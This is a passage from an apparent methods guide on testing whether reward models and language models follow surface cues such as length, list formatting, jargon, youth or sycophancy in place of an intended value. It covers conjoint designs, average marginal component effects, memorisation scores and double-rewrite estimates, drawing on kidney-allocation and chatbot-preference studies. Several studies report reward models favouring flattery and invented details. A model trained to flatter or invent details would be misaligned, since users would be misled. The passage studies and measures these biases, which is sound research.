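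In their own comparison, Movva and colleagues found that 43 of their method's top 50 features across five datasets significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The older method missed LMArena users' preference for headings and lists but found broader principles, so it may be worth running both. Neither is reliable for every kind of training data. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

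Other researchers look for cues directly in a reward model's scores. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, showed a language model responses with their scores, asked what the high-scoring ones had in common, and refined the suggestions over several rounds. Of 17 candidate biases in a leading open reward model, 10 held up on new prompts. One was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics, which few people would have thought to test for. Another was a preference for unsourced quotations from officials in answers about events that never happened, which the researchers then found was one case of a general preference for invented details. They warn that a description found this way may only correlate with the true cue, and recommend reading the examples. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language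 model to suggest such features in a single step.

### Cues from how the data were collected

Some cues come from the way developers assembled the dataset. Verhoeven and colleagues, whose work on rules like "longer is better" came up earlier, found two of these by measuring which training pairs a reward model has to memorise. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares how well models predict a choice when the pair was in their training data and when it was not:

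$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen over rejected}) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen over rejected}) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over models. The researchers trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, so that each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They put all of a person's choices in the same subsets, since otherwise a model could learn that person's preferences from their other pairs.

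Memorisation scores help to find cues because they are high for choices that break the model's rule. Suppose a network uses youth to predict choices on new kidney pairs but memorises the pairs it trains on, giving people's actual choice a probability of 90%. If people chose the younger patient, a model that had not seen the pair would give that choice 84.3%, so the memorisation score is only 0.06. If they chose the older patient, that probability is 15.7% and the score is 0.74. Most high-scoring choices would still be noise. People choose the older patient in 15.7% of the invented pairs. Of that, 11.3 points are agreement pairs in which someone departed from their usual preference, and 4.4 points are conflict pairs. Conflict pairs make up 28% of the high-scoring pairs, compared with 5% of the whole dataset, so an evaluator should look for patterns across many high-scoring pairs and not read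 much into any one of them.

Verhoeven and colleagues applied the measure to PRISM (57,900 pairs) and the English part of Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). They trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores from 84 features of each response and the information that came with the datasets. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

The responses in PRISM came from 21 chatbots, and which chatbot wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models never saw the chatbots' names, so they must have picked up on differences in style. They scored some chatbots' responses higher in general and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a response from a lower-scoring chatbot. This cue is easy to overlook because better chatbots do write better responses on average. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) also found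 biases towards particular models' styles when they tested five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another*, so the problem is not limited to small models trained for an experiment.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. They conclude that the models had memorised traces of the recruitment wave. But that wave was meant to recruit less educated people, so the data cannot fully separate the effects of recruitment and education. Unlike a chatbot's style, the recruitment wave is the same for both options in a pair, so it can only affect the model's choice by changing how much other features count. To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare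 the model's answers to prompts from the two groups.

These results are also associations, and five held-out runs per pair give a rough estimate. The reward models were small, built on a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters. When the researchers repeated a reduced version of the PRISM experiment with 3-billion-parameter models, the memorisation scores correlated strongly with the originals and mostly the same features mattered. They draw no conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters.

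### The list of rival cues

For each cue, the evaluator should record its correlation with the value, which is different from how well the cue predicts choices. In the kidney data, both attributes are already coded as +1 or −1 for each pair. If the order of the patients is random, the correlation is the share of agreement pairs minus the share of conflict pairs, or 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. For chatbot responses, judges first have to decide which response in each pair has more of the value. A few hundred pairs would give a usable estimate, provided that the cue doesn't influence the judges.

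None of the studies above measured this correlation against a separate human judgement of the value, so the table gives only the correlation's likely direction for the chatbot cues. The value is years of life gained in the first row and helpfulness in the others.

| Cue | Evidence that it predicts choices | Correlation with the value | Case in which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | People chose the younger patient in 84.3% of the invented pairs | 0.90 | A 60-year-old would gain 20 years, and a 30-year-old with a second illness would gain 10 |
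| Eloquence | 32.4% of chosen responses and 26.6% of rejected ones in *SEAL* | Probably positive | A clumsy response solves the user's problem, and a graceful one misunderstands it |
| Headings, lists and bold type | Raised the chance of winning by 19 points on LMArena | Probably positive | One plain sentence answers the question, and a neatly formatted guide leaves the answer out |
| Not mentioning sustainability | Mentioning it lowered the chance of winning by 34 points in Community Alignment | Probably positive, since the subject was usually irrelevant | A user asks how to travel with lower emissions |
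| Style of a favoured chatbot | Reward models scored some chatbots higher in PRISM, broadly in line with people's preferences | Probably positive | The favoured chatbot makes a factual error that a less favoured one avoids |

The cues most worth testing are those that correlate strongly with the value and also seem to affect the model's scores, because ordinary accuracy is least likely to expose them. A weakly correlated cue can still matter if people responded to it directly, for example by tending to pick whichever option came first.

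Sometimes nobody can think of a plausible entry for the last column. For example, it is hard to describe a response that is more helpful because it ignores the question, so relevance is probably part of helpfulness. The evaluator should then move relevance from the list of cues to the written target.

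## Building conjoint tasks that vary value and cue independently

With a written target and a list of cues, an evaluator can write choice tasks in which value and cue vary independently. Marketing researchers have had a method for this, called conjoint design, since the early 1970s. Each option combines several attributes, such as a patient's age, and each attribute has a few possible levels, such as 30 and 60. The researcher mixes the levels at random or according to a plan, asks people to choose between the options, and estimates how much each attribute affected their choices.

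Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), adapted the method for political science. They were responding to experiments such as one on immigration, in which researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so nobody could tell which of these influenced people. In their own experiment, 311 people each saw six pairs of fictional presidential candidates. The candidates had eight attributes, including religion, income and military service, and a computer randomly chose each attribute's level separately. People had to pick one candidate from each pair, which researchers call a forced choice.

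### The kidney example as a design

In the invented kidney example, each patient gains either 10 or 20 years of life and is either 30 or 60 years old. That makes four possible patients and six pairs. The last three columns of the table give the chance that each of three models picks patient A. The models' weights on life-years and youth are 2 and 0, 0 and 2, and 1 and 1. If the younger patient always gains more years in the training data, all three models fit that data equally well.

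| Patient A | Patient B | Kind of pair | Life-years only | Youth only | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, aged 30 | 10 years, aged 60 | Agreement | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 20 years, aged 60 | 10 years, aged 30 | Conflict | 88.1% | 11.9% | 50% |
| 20 years, aged 30 | 10 years, aged 30 | Only the value differs | 88.1% | 50% | 73.1% |
| 20 years, aged 60 | 10 years, aged 60 | Only the value differs | 88.1% | 50% | 73.1% |
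| 20 years, aged 30 | 20 years, aged 60 | Only the cue differs | 50% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 10 years, aged 30 | 10 years, aged 60 | Only the cue differs | 50% | 88.1% | 73.1% |

If a computer picks each attribute's level by coin toss and discards pairs of identical patients, one in six of the remaining pairs is a conflict pair, compared with one in 20 in the original training data. Half of the pairs that differ in both attributes are conflict pairs, so the correlation between value and cue falls from 0.90 to zero.

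Pairs that differ in one attribute show whether the model responds to it and in which direction, but not which attribute takes priority. Suppose two models both give life-years a weight of 2, but one gives youth a weight of 0.5 and the other a weight of 3. Both favour the patient who gains more life-years when only life-years differ, and the younger patient when only age differs. When one patient gains more life-years and the other is younger, the first model picks the patient who gains more 81.8% of the time, and the second does so 26.9% of the time.

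### The average marginal component effect

Researchers usually summarise a conjoint experiment with the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each attribute. This is the average change in the probability that an option is chosen when one attribute changes from level $t_0$ to level $t_1$:

$$\text{AMCE}(t_1, t_0) = \sum_s \big[P(\text{chosen} \mid t_1, s) - P(\text{chosen} \mid t_0, s)\big]\, p(s)$$

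Here $s$ is the combination of the option's other attributes and all the attributes of the competing option, and $p(s)$ is its weight.

If people care only about life-years, a patient who would gain 20 years wins 50% of contests against a rival with the same gain and 88.1% against a rival who would gain 10 years. Each kind of rival appears half the time, so the patient wins about 69% overall. By the same reasoning, a patient who would gain 10 years wins about 31% of the time, so the AMCE of life-years is 38 percentage points. The AMCE of youth is zero. For a model that uses only youth, the AMCE is zero for life-years and 38 points for youth. For the model with an even split, it is 21 points for each.

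When the computer draws each attribute independently, the evaluator can estimate the AMCE simply by subtracting the share of 10-year patients who were chosen from the share of 20-year patients who were chosen. In the original training data, people chose the younger patient 84.3% of the time and the older one 15.7%, so the same subtraction would give an effect of about 69 percentage points for youth, even though youth had no effect.

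The estimate doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model or any other theory of how people decide, so it remains valid for people who use thresholds or go by one decisive feature. It does assume that earlier pairs don't affect later choices, that an option's position doesn't matter, and that the levels are random, with every combination under study having some chance of appearing. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest checking the first assumption by comparing people's first choices with their later ones. With a language model, the evaluator can make sure it holds by starting a new conversation for each pair.

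### Which combinations to include

A full factorial design includes every combination of levels. Three attributes with two levels each produce eight patients and 28 pairs, few enough for one person to answer. Ten two-level attributes produce 1,024 patients and more than 500,000 pairs. The eight attributes in the presidential experiment allowed 186,624 different candidates, and people judged only 1,733 pairs. Random draws still worked because estimating an AMCE requires many candidates at each level of an attribute, but not every possible candidate.

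Older conjoint studies often used a fractional factorial design, which is a small, planned subset of the combinations. Suppose the kidney patients may also have dependents, and the evaluator uses only these four:

| Life-years gained | Age | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | Yes |
| 20 | 60 | No |
| 10 | 30 | No |
| 10 | 60 | Yes |

Although no two attributes are correlated, the plan can still mislead if the attributes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. If a model gives extra weight to patients who are both young and likely to gain a lot, part of that weight will look like a preference for patients with dependents. An evaluator who suspects an interaction should use the full set of eight.

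To measure an interaction, the evaluator calculates the AMCE of life-years separately for patients with and without dependents and takes the difference. Interactions also make the overall AMCE depend on the mix of patients. Suppose ten more years raise a patient's chance of being chosen by 30 percentage points if the patient has no dependents, but have no effect if the patient has dependents, and that this is true whoever the rival is. The overall AMCE is then 15 points if half the patients have dependents, but only 3 points if 90% do.

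Hainmueller and colleagues recommend weighting all combinations equally unless there is a strong reason to do otherwise, and warn that a researcher could choose weights that exaggerate an effect. Equal weights suit an evaluator who wants to know whether a model uses a cue at all. Weights based on how often each combination occurs in practice are better for estimating how often the cue would change real decisions.

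Some combinations are hard to believe. In an experiment about immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues ruled out doctors and scientists with less than two years of college. Occupation then depended on education, so they had to compare occupations among immigrants with the same education. Excluding combinations can be a bigger problem in a test of surface cues. If the evaluator drops 60-year-olds who would gain 20 years and 30-year-olds who would gain 10, only the agreement pair is left, in which the younger patient also gains more years. A better approach is to keep these patients and add a fact that makes them believable, such as a second illness. That fact may also affect choices, so some of the other patients should have it too.

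Random draws can also waste questions on pairs that reveal little. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, calculate in advance how often to ask each question so that the answers determine the weights as precisely as possible. For choices between two options, let $z$ be the difference between the options' attributes and $\pi(z)$ the share of pairs with that difference. The method picks the shares that maximise the determinant of

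$$V = \sum_z \pi(z)\, z z^\top$$

For kidney pairs that differ in both attributes, with a share $q$ of agreement pairs, this gives

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2q-1 \\ 2q-1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det V = 4q(1-q)$$

The determinant is zero at 100% agreement, where no amount of data could separate the weights. It is 0.19 at 95% agreement and reaches its maximum of 1 when half the pairs are conflict pairs. The calculation assumes the attributes' effects simply add up, so the evaluator should still include some pairs that differ in only one attribute.

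### When a reader fills in what is missing

If the evaluator randomises the patients' ages but leaves out the years they would gain, readers will probably assume that a 30-year-old has more to gain than a 60-year-old. If they assume gains of 20 and 10 years, people who care only about life-years will favour the younger patient, and the AMCE of youth will be 38 points, the same as for people who care only about youth.

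Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe the condition that this design violates. Two versions of a description are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything in the background, so that only beliefs about the attribute of interest differ. If $Z$ is the version and $B_i$ stands for reader $i$'s background beliefs, the condition is

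$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0)$$

To test whether this holds in practice, they asked 3,080 Americans to read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not. Everyone then answered placebo questions about things that the country's form of government should not have changed, such as its region, wealth and main religion ten years earlier. Those who read about a democracy were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States.

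Asking readers to think in the abstract did not help. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those and closely related matters, but large differences remained in beliefs about its region, wealth and religion. A conjoint design works by stating attributes, so it has the same limitation. If the descriptions give the years each patient would gain, readers no longer have to infer them from age, but they may still infer that the older patient is frailer or less likely to be offered another kidney. Adding more details can't fully solve this, because the descriptions eventually become implausible.

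The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the attribute. In one such story, an officer shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived, and the country stayed democratic, or died, and the army took over. Readers' background beliefs then differed much less between the two outcomes. An evaluator could not plausibly let chance decide a patient's age, but could let it decide life-years. For example, the hospital might have drawn lots for a drug that makes a transplant last ten years longer.

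A story that uses a lottery should state the odds of winning. When Dafoe and colleagues tried a lottery for places at a company's day-care centre, winners and losers still had somewhat different beliefs about the company, possibly because losers assumed there were only a few places.

Evaluators can also ask models placebo questions, for example by showing a model one patient's description in a fresh conversation and asking how healthy the patient is likely to be. If the answers depend on age, the model's preference for younger patients might be a preference for healthier ones. Evaluators should ask people the same questions, since a model that makes the same inference as people do has not necessarily learned the wrong value.

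### What an average can hide

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) object in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that political scientists often interpret average marginal component effects (AMCEs) as majority preferences, even though an AMCE can indicate the opposite of what most voters prefer.

The kidney design can produce such a case. Suppose 60% of people choose by life-years and pick the older patient if the gains are equal. The other 40% always pick the younger patient and consider life-years only if the ages are equal. Everyone tosses a coin between identical patients. For the majority, age matters only when the gains are equal, so being younger lowers a patient's chance of being chosen by 25 points on average. For the minority, it raises the chance by 50 points. The AMCE of youth is

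$$0.6 \times (-25) + 0.4 \times 50 = +5 \text{ points}$$

The AMCE favours youth, although 60% of people would give the kidney to the older of two otherwise identical patients.

Defenders of the AMCE reply that it was meant to measure how much an attribute changes the share of choices that an option wins, not to count majorities. In this example, younger patients do win 52.5% of all choices. A strong preference affects that share more than a weak one, as it does in real elections. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate if the candidates were otherwise identical, but handedness would hardly affect the result when they also differ in their policies. The defenders accept that conjoint experiments of the usual size can't show what fraction of people prefer an attribute, because each person answers too few questions.

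This is a good defence of the AMCE as a measure of vote shares, but evaluators need to know more than vote shares. In the same example, the AMCE of life-years is 40 points. A Bradley–Terry model with weights of 2.2 on life-years and 0.3 on youth would match both averages almost exactly, but in conflict pairs it would choose the patient who gains more life-years 87% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Evaluators should therefore compare the model with people on each kind of pair as well as on the averages.

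*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) reran six published conjoint studies on language models and found similar gaps. The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama models to simulate participants, giving each one a real participant's demographic details and the same pairs of profiles. In all 13 experiments, the models chose each attribute level at rates similar to people's. The mix of complete profiles they chose was similar only in some studies, and no model met the researchers' standard for predicting individual choices. The models' AMCEs often had the right direction but the wrong size.

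Even the good result for single attributes is weaker than it sounds. One of the two tests allowed a Hellinger distance of up to 0.3, where 0 means that two distributions are identical and 1 means that they don't overlap. In the kidney design, a model that uses only youth would differ from people who care only about life-years by an average of 0.14, so it would pass. It would fail the other test, which required a correlation above 0.7 between the models' shares and people's. But that test becomes easier to pass when attributes have different numbers of levels because, whoever is choosing, each level of a two-level attribute gets roughly half the choices and each level of a six-level attribute gets roughly a sixth.

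### Moral choices put to language models

The best-known conjoint study of moral choices is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. In 2018, Awad and colleagues reported results from about 40 million decisions made in 233 countries and territories. They calculated average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for nine attributes and found the strongest preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Most scenarios varied one characteristic of the potential victims at a time, along with circumstances such as whether they were crossing legally. The game therefore provides less evidence about trade-offs between characteristics, such as how people would weigh one child against two elderly people.

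Takemoto later tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all released by 2023, on Moral Machine scenarios. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising. The choices of PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed most from people's.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) included more trade-offs. It tested nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models might answer differently.

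In the first experiment, the descriptions gave each patient's age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependents. Nine of the 14 pairs differed in one attribute, and the other five involved trade-offs. When only one attribute differed, the models, like most people, generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The exception was dependents, where Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer and most people favoured those with more. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models matched people's choices when only dependents differed, but not when age and drinking differed as well.

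The descriptions left out how many years of life each patient would gain, so the preference for younger patients, among both people and models, can't be taken as a preference for youth itself.

The models also varied their answers much less than people did. The less popular patient in each pair received 17.31% of people's choices overall. For eight of the models, the figure ranged from 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). Each model answered the 14 questions 60 times, which is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people, so some of the gap is expected. Dickerson and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because a hospital would consult the same model repeatedly. If the model nearly always gives the majority's answer, users will not learn that many people disagree.

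The researchers also let people and models toss a coin instead of choosing. People did this fairly often, but the models rarely did, even when the option was worded as "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney". Evaluators who add such an option therefore shouldn't assume that a model will use it when two considerations are closely balanced.

A second experiment used a full factorial design with eight patients. They were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. For all 28 pairs, the researchers compared answers from 289 people with answers from 30 runs of each model, then ranked the patients by how often they were chosen.

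Every model agreed with people about the top two and bottom two patients. This agreement is weak evidence, since the patients ranked first and last are the best and worst on every attribute. Models and people differed in the middle of the ranking, where attributes conflict. People gave age more importance than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, but people sometimes preferred a 70-year-old to a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. Only two of the Gemini models ranked all eight patients as people did.

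The researchers found the same contrast with pairs from the stability study by Boerstler and colleagues. When one patient was better in every respect, the models chose as people did. On the controversial pairs, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years gained and the hours a patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

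Training on human choices brought some models closer to people. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. The models also came closer to people in how often they chose the lighter drinker and the patient with fewer dependents. But these are again shares for single attributes, and testing whether training had corrected the models' priorities would require looking separately at the pairs in which attributes conflict.

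### Putting the attributes in a story

All these tasks tell the model which facts to consider. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes tests of moral reasoning too easy. The scenarios usually omit irrelevant details, use loaded verbs such as "steal" and "save", and end with an explicit dilemma. Readers also expect a short text to mention only what matters. A model that chooses well between two rows of a table might still overlook the same facts in a doctor's notes.

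To test this, the researchers asked six models from 2024 and 2025 and a group of lay people to name the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them and reach a judgement. Almost 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs without being told who or what had written them. The researchers converted these comparisons into Bradley–Terry scores. On 12 scenarios from published datasets, four models scored higher than people at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest lead, 0.33, which corresponds to winning 58% of comparisons with a human answer.

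For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories with less loaded language and many irrelevant details. In one, a volunteer visits a home that wants to adopt a cat. The text mentions recent rain, a passing train and barking dogs, as well as three thin children in threadbare clothes. No model beat people at identifying the relevant features, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, −0.35, equivalent to winning 41% of comparisons. The models did about as well as people at linking reasons to the features and reaching a conclusion.

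The irrelevant details may explain the reversal, but the new stories also differed from the published ones in other ways, and the models could have seen the published ones in training. The human answers were the best of several for each scenario, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in writing style may have influenced the judges. Professional philosophers scored no higher than lay people on the new stories, which raises some doubt about whether the judges were rewarding moral skill. A choice task avoids the style problem because the model only names an option.

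An evaluator can combine the two approaches by placing conjoint attributes in an ordinary story. One kidney patient might be described like this:

> Ruth came in on the early bus with a flask of soup. She had turned 60 in March, and her sister had painted the kitchen yellow for the party. The surgeon said a new kidney would give her about 20 more years. It was still raining when she left.

Changing 60 to 30, 20 to 10, or both produces the other three patients while the rest of the story stays the same. Each choice needs a second story for the rival patient. Every combination of levels should appear equally often in both stories, so that the soup and the yellow kitchen don't become cues. A few people should read the stories and report each patient's age and expected gain, to confirm that readers notice both.

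The evaluator can then give the model the same pairs as stories and as tables. If the model chooses by life-years in the tables but by youth in the stories, it can apply the intended value when the relevant facts are set out, but does not reliably do so when it has to find them.

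## Changing one feature at a time with counterfactual pairs

An evaluator can make Ruth 30 instead of 60 by changing one number and leaving the rest of her story alone. Making a chatbot's answer longer, friendlier or more technical is harder, because these features run through the whole text. The evaluator has to rewrite the answer, or have a language model do it, and then compare the scores of the two versions. A counterfactual pair is two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one attribute.

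### Why natural texts mislead

It would take less work to compare unedited answers that have a feature with those that don't. Some of the early evidence that reward models favour long answers came from comparisons like this. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and score across 4,000 outputs from one language model. As with the regression weights discussed earlier, the correlation may be due to something that accompanies length, such as completeness.

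Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this comparison the naive method. Let $R(x, y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $w$ be 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. With $n_1$ answers of the first kind and $n_0$ of the second, the naive estimate is

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i, y_i)$$

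What the evaluator wants is the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same answer with and without the feature. It resembles the AMCE of a conjoint experiment, but in points of reward instead of percentage points of choice. A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions, and collecting more answers does not supply the other.

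### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

A language model can write the missing version. Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be answer $y$ rewritten so that the feature has the value $w$. Leaving out the prompt, the single-rewrite method compares each answer with its rewrite:

$$\tilde{\delta} = \begin{cases} R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y, 1)) - R(y) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

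Unfortunately, rewriters tidy up. GPT-4o corrected typos even when the researchers had told it to change nothing but the feature, so the comparison credits the feature with the effect of the corrections. RATE therefore rewrites the rewrite, restoring the feature to its original value, and compares the two rewritten texts:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y, 1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0)) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

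The researchers illustrate this with film reviews and a feature that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o rewrote "It wsa great to see smoe" as "Great to see some", and then rewrote that as "It was great to see some". The table gives the scores for that review and for one that starts with a consonant.

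| Review | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back | Effect of a vowel, one rewrite | Effect of a vowel, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Averaged over these two reviews, the effect of starting with a vowel is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two. The naive method gives −2.4, the difference between the two original scores.

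### When the errors cancel

Using two rewrites gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. Here $W$ is the feature, $Z$ is the attributes the rewriter never changes, and $\xi$ is the attributes it may change by accident, such as spelling.

The first assumption is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds an opening vowel as when it removes one. The other is that the score is a sum of two parts, $R_{W,Z}$ and $R_\xi$, so that the accidental changes are worth the same whether or not the feature is present. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

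$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = \big(R_{W,Z}(1, Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big) - \big(R_{W,Z}(0, Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big) = R_{W,Z}(1, Z) - R_{W,Z}(0, Z)$$

and the accidental changes drop out.

Either assumption can fail. Suppose a rewriter adds a worked example whenever it lengthens an answer and deletes one whenever it shortens an answer, and the reward model adds 0.5 points for an example. RATE will report an effect of 0.5 for length even if length itself doesn't change the score. If a reward model gives lists higher scores only in badly written answers, RATE will report no effect, because both rewrites are well written.

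Adding a feature can have a different effect from removing it, so Reber and colleagues calculate separate averages for answers that originally had the feature and answers that did not. The second average is the relevant one for an evaluator who worries that a chatbot will learn to pad its answers, because it starts from unpadded answers.

### Tests with known answers

To test whether the errors cancel in practice, the researchers used cases where they knew roughly what the effect should be, such as the film reviews, where it should be zero. As they raised the share of misspelled words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

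They also treated a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model. It judges whether a review is positive, so length should hardly affect its output. From about 9,000 reviews, they built a series of datasets in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive, until all the long reviews were positive and all the short ones negative. Across the series, the naive estimate of length's effect rose steeply, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate barely moved.

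An evaluator can use this test without knowing the true effect. If the estimate changes when the evaluator resamples the same texts to strengthen a correlation, the method is picking up that correlation. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

For leading reward models of the time, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than the naive method. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluations. Developers had designed one model to correct several biases in another, including length bias. By RATE's estimates, they achieved a smaller improvement than the naive method suggested, and may have accidentally made the new model penalise complexity.

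The paper's appendix includes eight randomly chosen answers to questions from Reddit, with scores for each version. On average, being longer adds 0.019 to the score when measured with one rewrite, and 0.002 when measured with two. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but in this sample most of the apparent effect of length came from the rewriting itself.

### Adding a human baseline

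RATE measures only the model. If people also prefer longer answers, a model that rewards length may be predicting their preferences correctly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to make pairs for both models and people to judge. It tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

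For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions and rewrite each answer twice, once to strengthen the feature and once to weaken it. Three people compared the two rewrites, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. For vagueness, the questions were about research on language processing, so the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

They report two measures. Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the version with more of it and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true. Then

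$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\big|$$

Skew is how often the model favours the feature, and people have a skew too. Miscalibration here means how often the model disagrees with the human majority, not the usual sense of how inaccurate its predicted probabilities are.

Four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. They favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. It was only 12.6% for list formatting, where both the models and people strongly favoured lists.

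An evaluator needs to measure both overall skew and agreement on individual pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was similar to people's, but they still disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs, so they must often have favoured the agreeable version where the majority did not. High agreement on lists is also weak evidence. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time and people did so about as often, so a model that always chose the list would disagree with people on only about one pair in ten. The result therefore does not show that the models can distinguish useful lists from unhelpful ones. If lists count as a surface cue under the written target, an adviser that shares people's preference for them still fails.

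There is also some doubt about how the researchers made the list pairs. The paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for turning a list back into prose should be. This is probably a printing error, but readers can't check.

The researchers then measured each feature directly, for example by counting words, and correlated the difference between the two versions with the choices. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The training data may explain part of the gap, because a model could have turned modest tendencies in the data into general rules. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained a list, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

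The human judgements on length were noisy. Among pairs where a majority preferred one version, agreement averaged 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 66.7%. Three people tossing coins would average 75%. People leaned towards shorter answers overall, but the majority on any one pair was close to arbitrary, so any model would have disagreed with it fairly often. A model that always chose the shorter version would have had a miscalibration of 33.7%.

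### The dispute over length bias

Reber and colleagues found that length has little effect on scores, while Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour length much more than people do. These findings are compatible, although they appear to conflict. The difference between them may be partly due to the studies testing different models on different questions.

A skew of 60.1% is not far from the 50% of a model that ignores length. Skew measures how often the longer version scores higher, by any margin. If the score differences follow a bell curve, a skew of 60.1% means the longer version scores only a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. The effect of length on scores can therefore be small, as RATE suggests, and the naive method exaggerates it. Even a small effect can be a mistake, though, and the gap between models and people is large because people tend to prefer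 the shorter version.

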